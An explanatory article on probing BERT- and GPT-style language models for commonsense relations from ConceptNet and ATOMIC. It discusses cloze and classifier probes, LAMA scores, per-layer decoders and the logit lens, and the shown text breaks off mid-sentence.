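# Probing BERT-style and GPT-style models for commonsense relations, layer by layer

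## Commonsense relations, model layers and probes

Probing tests what information a trained neural network holds in its internal states. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, takes the vectors it computes while processing a text, and tries to recover a known property of the text from them. Since about 2019, researchers have applied the method to commonsense knowledge, meaning everyday facts that people rarely state because everyone knows them, such as that a knife cuts or that a person who is thanked feels pleased. Language models process text in a stack of layers, so a researcher can run the same test at every layer and plot accuracy against depth. Whether the highest point of that curve shows where the model holds the knowledge depends on what the facts look like, how each layer computes its output, and what the probe does with that output.

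### Everyday knowledge as triples

A commonsense relation is a typed link between everyday concepts or events. It is usually written as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (knife, UsedFor, cutting), which can also be written as UsedFor(knife, cutting). Much of the test material comes from the collections ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a crowdsourcing project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph of over 8 million words and phrases joined by over 21 million weighted links, with 36 core relations. IsA puts a thing in a category (a mango is a fruit). UsedFor gives its purpose (a net is used for catching fish), AtLocation gives a place where it is likely to be found (a wrench is likely to be in a garage), and HasProperty gives a characteristic (a rose is red).

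ConceptNet's total size overstates how much commonsense knowledge it holds. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, count 3.4 million English triples in version 5.7 and classify 90% of them as taxonomy or word meaning. Shen and Kejriwal (2022), in *Understanding Substructures in Commonsense Relations in ConceptNet*, drew 4 million triples at random from the whole graph and got 1.5 million of the vague type RelatedTo, but only 13,212 for UsedFor, 4,497 for AtLocation and 3,573 for HasProperty. A score "on ConceptNet" therefore depends heavily on which relations the experimenter kept. The relation labels are also coarse. Shen and Kejriwal clustered the triples within three of the larger relations and found considerable sub-structure in each. HasProperty, which they did not cluster, is similarly broad, covering a rose being red, thirst being uncomfortable and meat being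 something one stores in the freezer.

ATOMIC is about events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, took some 24,000 short event phrases from stories, books and other text, replaced the people in them with placeholders, and paid crowd workers to write down what probably came before, what would probably follow, and why. The result was 877,000 if-then triples with nine relations. An "x" at the front of a relation's name refers to the person who acts and an "o" to anyone else. Take the event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee":

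- xIntent, the motive: PersonX wanted to be helpful.
- xNeed, the precondition: PersonX needs to put the coffee in the filter.
- xWant, what PersonX will want to do next: add cream and sugar.
- xEffect, what happens to PersonX: PersonX gets thanked.

A fifth relation, xReact, describes how PersonX feels afterwards; for example, someone who gives a compliment feels good. Of the remaining four, xAttr describes how others see PersonX, while oReact, oWant and oEffect describe what other people feel, want and experience.

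Hwang and colleagues later expanded the collection to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, partly by adding a filtered part of ConceptNet. They sorted the relations into three groups.

| Group | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical-entity (7) | ObjectUse, AtLocation, MadeUpOf, HasProperty, CapableOf, Desires, NotDesires | (bread, ObjectUse, make french toast) |
| Social-interaction (9) | xIntent, xNeed, xReact, xWant, xEffect, xAttr, oReact, oWant, oEffect | (X runs out of steam, xReact, tired) |
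| Event-centred (7) | Causes, HinderedBy, xReason, isAfter, isBefore, HasSubEvent, isFilledBy | (X adopts a cat, HinderedBy, X is allergic to cats) |

ObjectUse corresponds to ConceptNet's UsedFor but is broader. It includes odd but feasible uses supplied by crowd workers, so a popcorn bucket can hold popcorn or serve as a hat. The relations here also vary widely in size, from 165,590 triples for ObjectUse to 334 for xReason.

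### How these triples differ from encyclopedic facts

Methods built for encyclopedic facts do not carry over directly to commonsense knowledge, because a commonsense question often has several correct answers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the Eiffel Tower, which stands in one city, with an apple, which may be red, green, yellow or something in between. Rice, meat and bread all correctly complete "People eat ____", so a test that accepts only the recorded word will mark sensible answers as wrong. Gupta and colleagues dropped gap-filling for that reason and had their models judge whole statements true or false. Sap and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, in which the workers' answers are a spread of likely inferences with no single correct label.

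Commonsense triples are also less definitely true than fixed facts. Hwang and colleagues had crowd workers rate 3,000 random triples from each of several collections. The workers accepted 91.3% of the new ATOMIC triples and 88.6% of those from ConceptNet's commonsense portion, and they rated most of the accepted social triples "sometimes or likely" rather than "always or often". Further information can overturn such a triple. For example, "X can't read" is a plausible obstacle to X's writing stories until one learns that X has written stories before. Hwang and colleagues valued this kind of uncertainty and removed fixed geographic facts, such as Shenzhen being in China, from what they imported. Because the workers rejected some triples, a model that agreed with them perfectly would still disagree with part of the answer key in a probe built from these collections.

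The answers also differ in form. *Entities as Experts*, a 2020 paper on models with a memory for named entities, notes that the missing words in ConceptNet test sentences are mostly ordinary ones like "fly", "cry" and "happy", whereas those in encyclopedic tests are names and dates. ATOMIC's entries are phrases averaging 2.7 words, and many will not fit a one-word gap. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) recast ATOMIC as prompts with written-out answers, which averaged 16 tokens.

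The border between commonsense and encyclopedic relations isn't sharp. ConceptNet contains some facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and many encyclopedic relations also have several right answers. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) found in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that models did very poorly on some of those relations. For language models, a more important difference is probably how often text states the fact. Sap and colleagues chose crowd workers over automatic extraction because of reporting bias, which means that what people write down is a skewed sample of what they know.

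### What a layer does

BERT-style and GPT-style models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for token i is written h_i^(0) at the start and h_i^(l) after layer l. A probe takes h_i^(l), called the hidden state, as its input. BERT-base, the smaller of two models Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence has 120 hidden states that can be probed.

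Each layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between tokens: for every position it computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. In "A knife is used for", attention can carry something about "knife" over to the position of "for". Then comes a small feed-forward network, the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing between tokens. Both steps add their result to what was already there. With a for the attention update and m for the MLP update,

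h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

and, applying this from the first layer upwards,

h_i^(l) = h_i^(0) + the sum of a_i^(k) + m_i^(k) over all layers k from 1 to l.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the derivation in this form. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that one can treat approximately as part of the neighbouring weights. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel that layers read from and write to but that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there until another removes it, and they saw hints that some components remove information in this way.

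The hidden state after layer 9 is the starting vector plus eighteen updates, so a probe that succeeds there may be detecting information that layer 3 added. The hidden state at each token also includes information from elsewhere in the sentence, because attention mixes it in at every layer.

### Masked and left-to-right models

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model on a version of the cloze test, in which missing words must be filled in. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of these with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token, and each position can use only itself and the tokens to its left. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, calls the two families masked and autoregressive, and notes that autoregressive models are usually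 much larger. Comparing BERT with GPT can therefore easily become a comparison of sizes. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by making BERT-base the same size as the first GPT, with an almost identical architecture apart from the restriction on attention, though the two still differed in training task and training text.

Today's chat assistants descend from GPT-style models. BERT and GPT-2 (2019) are not a guide to the knowledge in current systems, but GPT-2 in particular remains a standard model for research on model internals.

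The direction of attention determines which positions are useful to probe. In the sentence "A knife is used for cutting", BERT's hidden state at "knife" can contain information about "cutting" because each token can attend to tokens on both sides. In GPT-2, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the hidden state at "knife" would be the same if the sentence ended with "spreading" instead, and no probe could recover from it which of the two words followed. The first position in GPT-2 with access to both "knife" and "cutting" is "cutting".

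When the missing word in a test sentence is token i, Petroni and colleagues read BERT's answer from the hidden state of the mask token, h_i, and a left-to-right model's answer from the hidden state of the token just before the gap, h_(i−1). *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) notes that LAMA, their set of gap sentences, tests left-to-right models only on sentences that end with the missing word. "A ____ is used for cutting" would be an unfair question for GPT-2, which would have to answer after reading only "A", while BERT can use the whole sentence.

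BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and classification tasks use the marker's final vector as a summary of the text. This vector can also be probed, but Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until the model is trained further on a task. A weak result there is therefore little evidence about the rest of the model.

### Two kinds of probe

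In a cloze probe, the model fills a gap in a sentence that states the relation, such as "A knife is used for ____." The model's output layer takes the final hidden state h at the position used to predict the missing word and computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The answer counts as correct if "cutting" ranks first. *Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense* (2020) similarly converts (Bird, CapableOf, Fly) to "Birds can ____". The researcher trains nothing, so the answer cannot come from the probe. A limitation is that the model has to produce one particular word in response to one particular wording.

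Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a classifier probe as a function from the model's representation at layer l to some property of the input. To test for UsedFor, a researcher would run many word pairs through the frozen model, collect the hidden states at layer l, and train a small classifier on most of them to predict the relation. The classifier then has to label held-out pairs correctly, with (knife, cutting) as UsedFor and (knife, drawer) as AtLocation. Repeating this for every layer gives the layer profile. A pair can pass this test even if the model would never complete a sentence about knives with "cutting". But the classifier has seen labelled examples of the relation, and Belinkov stresses that its score depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model.

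Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained classifiers at every layer of three GPT-style models to distinguish synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated pairs, using hidden states averaged over all tokens in the prompt. Accuracy at the best layer was mostly only 0.02 to 0.07 above the average over all layers, and the best layer varied by relation and model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports large differences between models for semantic roles (who did what to whom), with the best layer at 92% of the depth of GPT-2 Small, 71% of GPT-2 Medium and 17% of the even smaller Pythia-70M.

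If a probe's accuracy on UsedFor peaks at layer 9, that layer may have added the information. Earlier layers may instead have added it, and layer 9 may happen to hold it in a form that suits this kind of classifier. The classifier may also have learned a regularity in the word pairs that has little to do with purpose. Belinkov also asks whether the model uses what the probe found, which remains uncertain even if the peak is genuine. A probe could recover a knife's purpose from layer 9 even if that information played no part in how the model completes the sentence. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and observing the output, as causal tracing does.

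## Cloze probes at the output layer

LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences from Petroni and colleagues, became the usual starting point for cloze probes of commonsense relations. Its ConceptNet part covers 16 relations with 11,458 facts, each with a single-token tail.

### One triple through LAMA

Petroni and colleagues tested UsedFor(pond, fish) with the prompt "A pond is for ____." To make it, they searched the Open Mind Common Sense sentences for one containing both words, chose at random if they found several, and blanked out the tail, "fish". The ranking includes only the roughly 21,000 tokens shared by the vocabularies of all the models compared. BERT-large's top five were "swimming" (27%), "fishing" (25%), "bathing" (14%), "fish" (6%) and "recreation" (5%). The recorded answer is fourth, so this ranking as it stands scores 0 on P@1. It would score 1 on P@10, which accepts the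 answer anywhere in the top ten.

Because some questions have several answers, Petroni and colleagues removed any other tails recorded in the data for the same head and relation before ranking. If ConceptNet also listed swimming, fishing and bathing as uses of a pond, "fish" would move up to first place and count as a hit.

| Model | Direction of reading | Training text (words) | ConceptNet P@1 (%) |
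|---|---|---|---|
| fairseq-fconv | left to right | 103 million | 3.6 |
| Transformer-XL | left to right | 103 million | 5.7 |
| ELMo | one pass each way | 800 million | 6.1 |
| ELMo 5.5B | one pass each way | 5.5 billion | 6.2 |
| BERT-base | both sides at once | 3.3 billion | 15.6 |
| BERT-large | both sides at once | 3.3 billion | 19.2 |

A baseline that ignores the head and always gives the relation's most frequent tails scores 4.8, so fairseq-fconv did worse than a fixed guess. BERT did much better than the baseline, but it's hard to say why it also beat the left-to-right models, because they were trained on about a thirtieth as much text and also couldn't use any words after the gap. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since ELMo 5.5B was trained on more than BERT and still scored 6.2.

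No GPT model appears in the table. Petroni and colleagues left out the first GPT because its vocabulary is all lowercase. They left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the large version, and the small one had done very poorly at answering factual questions.

### Testing GPT-style models

A GPT-style model fills a gap by predicting the next token, so the gap has to come last. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) therefore put the missing word at the end of all 40 prompts, which let them use the same prompts for BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and Meta's GPT-style model Llama-3.

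The alternative is to compare whole sentences. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, write out one sentence per candidate answer and see which the model finds most probable. For a GPT-style model, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens,

log p(w_1 … w_n) = log p(w_1) + log p(w_2 | w_1) + … + log p(w_n | w_1 … w_(n−1)).

In an example from Wiland and colleagues, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 and the same sentence with three other capitals scores −7.1, −8.4 and −9.8. The model is right because the true sentence scores highest. BERT doesn't define a probability for a whole sentence, so Wiland and colleagues mask each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. They also mask the rest of the word to the right of the current token, because otherwise words made of several tokens would score too high.

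This method accepts answers of any length and works for both model families. But random guessing among four sentences is right a quarter of the time, so the scores are not comparable with P@1 over 21,000 words. The method also needs a list of options with exactly one right answer. Wiland and colleagues built their lists from encyclopedic facts and left out the relation between an object and its material, because their source often lists only a few of the materials. That relation is close to ConceptNet's MadeOf, and most commonsense relations would have the same problem.

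Researchers now also test large models on ConceptNet by prompting them. *Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025) uses one type of prompt that names the relation in an instruction and another that gives a few examples instead. The model must then follow the instruction or infer the pattern as well as know the fact, so these scores can't be treated as a continuation of the LAMA results for newer models.

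### Candidates, wording and relations

P@1 falls when the model has more candidates to choose from. Loureiro and Jorge (2022), in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision*, gave BERT-large a separate vocabulary entry for each word sense in WordNet, a dictionary database, so that "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device became different tokens. On SenseLAMA, the test they built for this model, ConceptNet P@1 was 13.86 with 4,960 common senses as candidates and 4.55 with all 117,659. The larger candidate set explains only part of this drop, because the test items also differ. The version with fewer candidates has 1,032 ConceptNet items, all about common concepts, while the full version has 3,541 and includes rare ones.

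The input also affects the result. Loureiro and Jorge normally put a dictionary definition of the head word before the sentence. Without the definition, the result falls from 13.86 to 10.17.

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, tested BERT on 37 ConceptNet relations. They turned each triple into a sentence using a pattern for its relation and masked the tail, as in "children and ____ are opposite". They then counted how often the answers recorded in ConceptNet were among BERT's top K words (hits@K).

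| Model and averaging | hits@1 (%) | hits@10 (%) | hits@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, every triple counts equally | 5.85 | 14.32 | 31.52 |
| BERT-large, every triple counts equally | 5.49 | 14.13 | 30.23 |
| BERT-base, every relation counts equally | 5.94 | 17.82 | 38.52 |
| BERT-large, every relation counts equally | 7.99 | 19.45 | 41.14 |

Whether the larger model is better depends on how the scores are averaged, because a few relations supply a large share of the triples. Both sets of scores are far below BERT-large's 19.2 on LAMA, which had fewer relations and used sentences people wrote about the individual facts.

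Hits@100 varied widely by relation, exceeding 70% for MadeOf, ReceivesAction and NotCapableOf but staying below 20% for IsA and DefinedAs. These scores don't rank what BERT has learned, because SenseLAMA gives nearly the opposite order for two of the relations. On its easier version, IsA reaches 87.5% within the top 100 and ReceivesAction 31.6%. Both tests used BERT and ConceptNet, but with different triples, sentences and candidates. SenseLAMA also has few items for some relations, including 19 for ReceivesAction and 18 for MadeOf.

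In a sample of 100 MadeOf sentences, Kwon and colleagues found "wood" near the top of the predictions for most of them, whatever the object was, and "metal" and "glass" for more than 70%. MadeOf's score is high because many things are made of these materials, so the guesses are often right, though they are wrong for butter. Loureiro and Jorge give a similar example, in which unmodified BERT completes "A mouse is made of ____" with "wood", "clay" and "bone".

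Kwon and colleagues also compared Synonym with Antonym, two relations that should never share a correct answer. BERT-large gave the same top word for both in 58% of cases. When they checked BERT-large's answers to the synonym sentences against the list of antonyms, hits@10 was 40%, compared with 31% for BERT-base. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences, so a model that predicts words from context tends to mix them up.

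Cao and colleagues later found some of the same confusion in Llama-3. They tested six relations between nouns: broader term, narrower term, whole, part, opposite and synonym. Over 30 ordered pairs of relations, they measured how consistently a model ranks the answers to one relation above the answers to the other. On average, BERT-base separated 7.5 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 separated 12.3. Crowd workers who filled in the same blanks separated 21.3, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the prompts and the answer key. Much stronger models have appeared since Llama-3's release in 2024, and these figures don't show how those models would perform.

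*Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the ConceptNet test on 32 relations with more models. GPT-3 clearly outperformed GPT-1 and GPT-2, and larger models generally did better within each family.

### Choosing the relation instead of the tail

ATOMIC's tails are mostly phrases, which won't fit a one-token gap. Bauer and Bansal (2021), in *Identify, Align, and Integrate*, avoided this problem by masking the relation instead. They gave each relation one word ("wants" for xWant, "needs" for xNeed, "intends" for xIntent, "feels" for xReact, "is" for xAttr) and had BERT choose between two of these words in a sentence such as "PersonX puts out a fire. PersonX ____ to receive recognition." The right answer is "wants". They tested BERT before and after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the same task.

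| Pair | What usually follows the gap | Always giving the commoner answer (%) | BERT as it came (%) | Fine-tuned BERT, best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xWant or xReact | "to" + verb, or adjective | 52 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| xReact or xNeed | adjective, or "to" + verb | 55 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| xIntent or xAttr | "to" + verb, or adjective | 59 | 61.6 | 98.4 |
| xIntent or xNeed | "to" + verb in both | 50 | 51.2 | 87.8 |
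| xWant or xNeed | "to" + verb in both | 57 | 57.1 | 82.2 |
| xReact or xAttr | adjective in both | 55 | 56.7 | 80.5 |
| xWant or xIntent | "to" + verb in both | 57 | 57.0 | 75.3 |

Grammar alone can distinguish xWant from xReact. "PersonX feels to receive recognition" and "PersonX wants accomplished" are both ungrammatical, so a reader could choose correctly from the word after the gap without knowing anything about the event. The full results fit this explanation. Of the 18 pairs of relations Bauer and Bansal tested, fine-tuned BERT scored below 90% only on the four whose answers share a grammatical form, and it scored at least 93.9% on the other 14.

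Before fine-tuning, BERT scores 61.6% on xIntent and xAttr, so the grammatical clue doesn't always help it. This may be because "PersonX is to receive recognition" is also grammatical, and "is" is far more common than "intends". A baseline that always gives the more common answer is too weak to measure the effect of grammar. A classifier that sees only the first word after the gap would be a better baseline, and would probably score close to 99% on xWant and xReact.

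The pairs with matching grammar are therefore the informative ones. On these, BERT without fine-tuning did hardly better than always giving the more common answer. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 18 to 38 points above that baseline, so the model could learn from examples to tell the relations apart. We can't tell from the scores how much of this knowledge it had beforehand. The 75.3% for xWant and xIntent is also hard to read as a failure, because both words are reasonable in some cases. For example, someone who puts out a fire in order to be recognised presumably still wants recognition afterwards.

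In another part of their test, where the model decides whether an inference concerns PersonX or other people, Bauer and Bansal did remove plural forms that would have given away the answer. Off-the-shelf BERT scored 66%, 32% and 63% on the three versions, below the 70% to 75% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

### Why a miss does not prove ignorance

Many of the answers marked wrong are good ones. For "Time is ____", ConceptNet's sentence has "finite", and BERT-large offered "short", "passing" and "precious". For "Birds have ____", it ranked "wings" first and the recorded answer, "feathers", third. Cao and colleagues note that some scoring rules make a perfect score impossible. If "orange" appears once with the answer "fruit" and once with "color", and only the top word counts, no model can get more than half. To avoid this, they accept any word from a set of right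 answers. Loureiro and Jorge consider P@10 more representative than P@1, and switching to P@10 raises the ConceptNet score on the easier SenseLAMA items from 13.86 to 43.51.

A miss may also come from the prompt's wording. In an earlier experiment that Cao and colleagues review, BERT's accuracy at naming the category of a thing fell from 0.68 to 0.44 when the noun was plural instead of singular. BERT presumably still stored the fact that a robin is a bird when the sentence was about robins. The article also matters. BERT-large completes "a hammer is a" with "hammer", "tool" and "weapon", but "a hammer is an" with "object", "instrument" and "axe". Petroni and colleagues accept that another wording might have worked better and call their scores a lower bound on how much knowledge the models store.

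The single-token rule excludes from the test any fact whose answer the model's tokeniser splits, so the excluded facts vary by model. Wiland and colleagues calculate that RoBERTa-base would lose 63% of the facts in an average relation from LAMA's main encyclopedic part. The loss is probably smaller for ConceptNet, where fewer tails are rare names, but the rule still excludes phrases such as "make french toast" for every model.

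*Specializing Pre-trained Language Models for Better Relational Reasoning via Network Pruning* (Ren and Zhu, 2022) argues that BERT holds more knowledge than LAMA shows. Ren and Zhu divided LAMA's ConceptNet sentences into training and test sets and, for each relation, learned which of BERT-base's weights to switch off, leaving the others unchanged. P@1 on the test sentences rose from 12.9 to 43.8. Switching off random weights gave 0.4, and switching off the weights chosen for a different relation gave 3.8.

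The procedure adds no new weights, but it learns which existing ones to keep from thousands of answers. This training could, for instance, make "wood" even more likely after "made of". On a second set of ConceptNet triples, with new wording and no overlap with LAMA's, the score rose from 8.3 to 14.3. This suggests that BERT holds some knowledge that the ordinary test misses, though less than the jump to 43.8 implies.

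### Why a hit does not prove relational knowledge

A cloze score is a lower bound on what a model knows only if the model's correct answers come from knowledge. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together. "Birds" and "fly" often appear in the same sentence, so a model could fill the gap in "Birds can ____" from that association without representing the CapableOf relation. Kwon and colleagues (2022) compared probe results with how often heads and tails occur together in text, and concluded that the probability of the tail given the head strongly affects what masked models learn.

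Loureiro and Jorge tested a simple form of this explanation. They ignored the relation and answered each question with the word sense whose vector was nearest to the head's. On WordNet relations, such as broader terms and opposites, this method had a P@1 of 26.1, against 21.2 for the gap sentences. On ConceptNet it scored 3.1 against 10.2, so the words that express the relation do contribute to BERT's ConceptNet answers. LAMA's frequency baseline, which uses the relation and ignores the head, also scores well below BERT. Neither baseline rules out that BERT picks a tail that is both common for the relation and loosely associated with the head.

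Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation into LAMA's sentences and compared how models ranked answers to the original and negated versions. BERT-large gives "fly" a probability of 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". Over the ConceptNet sentences, the rank correlation between its answers to the two versions was 0.886. Rankings for sentences with the same pattern but different subjects were generally less alike, so adding "not" usually changed BERT's answers less than changing the subject did.

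When ConceptNet sentences were negated, BERT-large's top word stayed the same in only 31% of the pairs, so it would be too strong to say that the model ignores negation. But the new top word isn't necessarily correct. The task is also odd, because a model has to fill the gap, and people seldom write down what birds can't do. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are rare in the training text. When they trained a BERT model further to label sentences from a small artificial language as true or false, it handled negation perfectly.

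They also put a misleading word in front of the question. After "Talk? Birds can ____", BERT-large gives "talk" 82% and "fly" 8%. On 146 ConceptNet questions that the model had answered correctly, adding a plausible wrong answer in front made it miss 83%, and it still missed 71% with twenty neutral sentences in between. Even a randomly chosen word made it miss 52%. Random words caused losses of only 13% to 27% on the encyclopedic facts from Wikidata, so BERT's correct commonsense answers seem to have been especially fragile.

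*Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-Trained Language Models* found a related weakness in GPT, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The models often answered paired questions inconsistently, even though a correct answer to one should lead to a correct answer to the other.

These failures show that a correct answer on one sentence is poor evidence that the model can use the fact in other contexts. They are weaker evidence that the fact is missing. In the misprimed sentence, an association with "fly" may still have been present but outweighed by a tendency to repeat a recent word. The output layer shows only which word ranked higher in the end, so checking whether "fly" ranked higher earlier requires reading predictions from the layers below.

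## Reading the answer from intermediate layers

During training, BERT's output layer receives only final hidden states. It can also take the hidden state from layer 6, because every layer of BERT-base produces a vector of 768 numbers, but the result is hard to interpret. If layer 6 represents "fly" differently from layer 12, the output layer may rank an unrelated word first even though layer 6 contains the information. Researchers have dealt with this mismatch by training a new decoder for each layer, by translating the hidden state into the form the final layer produces, and by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation.

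### A decoder for every layer

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) trained twelve decoders for BERT-base, one per layer. Each decoder has 24,459,834 parameters and the same design as BERT's own output layer. A small network turns the hidden state into a new vector of 768 numbers, and a linear layer turns that vector into a probability for each of about 30,000 tokens. Wallat and colleagues froze BERT, initialized each decoder with the original output layer's weights, and trained the decoders to fill in masked words in about 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

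Wallat and colleagues ran LAMA's fill-in-the-blank sentences through all twelve of BERT's layers. By their count, LAMA has 12,514 ConceptNet items, about a thousand more than Petroni and colleagues listed. Accuracy rose with each layer, slowly at first and then steeply after layer 8. Wallat and colleagues concluded that relational knowledge sits mainly in the last few layers. They also point out that BERT's last layers specialise in predicting masked words, which is also the probe's task, so the late rise need not mean that BERT stores the knowledge in those layers.

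| Probe set | Items | P@1 at the last layer (%) | P@1 over all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 12,514 | 15 | 21 |
| T-REx (Wikidata facts) | 34,017 | 29 | 34 |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,528 | 10 | 15 |
| SQuAD (rewritten quiz questions) | 305 | 13 | 20 |

The gap between the last two columns is the paper's main finding. For ConceptNet, Google-RE and SQuAD, Wallat and colleagues say the last layer has "forgotten" about 33% of the answers found somewhere in the model, and 18% for T-REx. (Calculating from the rounded ConceptNet scores gives 29%.) For example, the decoder at layer 10 completes "Rocky Balboa was born in ____" with "Philadelphia", which drops to rank 26 at the last layer.

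### Has the last layer forgotten anything?

How strong this evidence is depends on how one calculates the total over all layers. The paper's formula is

total = the maximum over layers l of P^l@1

where P^l@1 is the score of layer l. Read literally, this is the score of the single best layer, but that can't be what the table reports. On T-REx, only 7% of the 41 relations, or about three, do better at an earlier layer than at the last one. To lift the average from 29 to 34, those three would have to gain almost 70 points each. The paper's prose describes a different quantity, which counts a question as answered if any of the twelve decoders gets it right. With c_i^(l) equal to 1 if the decoder at layer l ranks the answer to question i first, and 0 otherwise, the total over N questions is

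total = (1/N) × the sum over questions i of max over l of c_i^(l).

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in an extended version of *BERTnesia*, use this rule explicitly when they compare models fact by fact.

Adding decoders can never lower a total of this kind, because a correct answer from any decoder counts and wrong answers from the others aren't penalized. At the last layer, BERT misses 85% of the ConceptNet questions. To raise the total from 15% to 21%, the other eleven decoders together need to answer about 7% of those. If their successes were independent, each would need to get only 0.7% of them right. LAMA's frequency baseline scored 4.8% on ConceptNet. The decoders' successes certainly overlap, so this calculation doesn't estimate the gain expected from chance, but six points is a small gain for eleven extra attempts.

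Such gains are especially easy to get on commonsense questions because these often have several good answers. If one layer's decoder completes "A pond is for ____" with the recorded "fish" and the next with "swimming", only the first counts as right, though the second layer may not have lost any knowledge. Wallat and colleagues compare the total only with the single decoder at the last layer. A better baseline would be twelve decoders trained on the last layer from different random starts, with their answers combined by the same rule.

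Wallat and colleagues' results for fine-tuned models give a rough idea of the noise. They report that a BERT model further trained on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a given passage, no longer answered 40% of the ConceptNet questions that BERT had answered at some layer. It also answered new ones, equal to 13% of BERT's total, which they count as newly acquired knowledge. Some may be, but marking answers in Wikipedia passages seems an unlikely way to learn what rocks are like, and a model trained to rank search results gained the same 13%. Part of the gain probably comes from small changes in which of several plausible words ranks first.

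The same fine-tuned model provides better evidence that last layers can lose information. On ConceptNet it scores 7% at the last layer and 15% over all layers, a wider gap than BERT's. On T-REx, the fine-tuned models score almost the same as BERT up to layer 6 and diverge only above it, probably because fine-tuning changed the upper layers to suit a task that doesn't involve naming missing words. The evidence for forgetting in BERT itself is weaker. In 2020, Wallat and colleagues described 7% of T-REx relations as "forgotten" in BERT's last layer. The 2021 version gives the same figure but describes these relations as best captured at an earlier layer, which is closer to what they measured.

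### What the decoders contribute

The decoders may also supply some of the knowledge. Each is more than a fifth of the size of BERT and its output layer combined, and most of its parameters are in word vectors, one for each word it can predict. BERT learned the original versions of these vectors during training, and such vectors tend to reflect which words occur in similar contexts. A decoder might therefore produce "fly" from a hidden state that contains little more than "birds".

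Wallat and colleagues partly tested this by starting the decoders from random weights. In the 2020 version, they report no significant difference at the early and middle layers but worse results at the last few, where accuracy climbs. In the 2021 version, they report no significant difference in performance, only longer training. If the earlier result is right, part of the climb after layer 8 depends on weights inherited from the original output layer, which fit the late layers best.

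The decoders probably learned few ConceptNet facts from their own training text. With 15% of 2 million tokens masked, one pass through the text gives them about 310,000 words to predict, far fewer than they have parameters. But they could easily have learned which words are common and which fit a given sentence pattern. Training decoders of the same size on a BERT with untrained layers would help separate what the decoders learn themselves from what BERT provides.

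### The logit lens

GPT-style models allow a simpler approach. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's own output layer to the hidden state after every layer and called the method the logit lens, after the raw scores, or logits, that softmax turns into probabilities. It relies on the hidden state being a running sum. If W_U is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for each word, the model's final scores are

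LayerNorm[h^(l) + the sum of all updates after layer l] × W_U

and the logit lens simply leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h^(l)) = LayerNorm[h^(l)] × W_U.

For "A knife is used for", a researcher would read the hidden state at "for" after each layer and note the first layer where "cutting" ranks highest.

nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers of a 48-layer GPT-2 model sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and layers after that gave better guesses. In a sentence about a "model with 175 billion parameters", the lens gave "million" after "175" in the middle layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. Halfway through the layers, the model's final prediction often already ranked near the top.

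These readings make sense only because GPT-2's layers use roughly the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist notes that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information or changing its output, but the logit lens would then produce nonsense. An unreadable early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer contains no information about the answer. Nostalgebraist also expects the hidden states to hold information that doesn't appear as a prediction of the next word.

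Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show how badly the method can fail. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model similar in design to GPT-2, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word at more than half the layers is often just the input token. They give two reasons why early layers can look empty:

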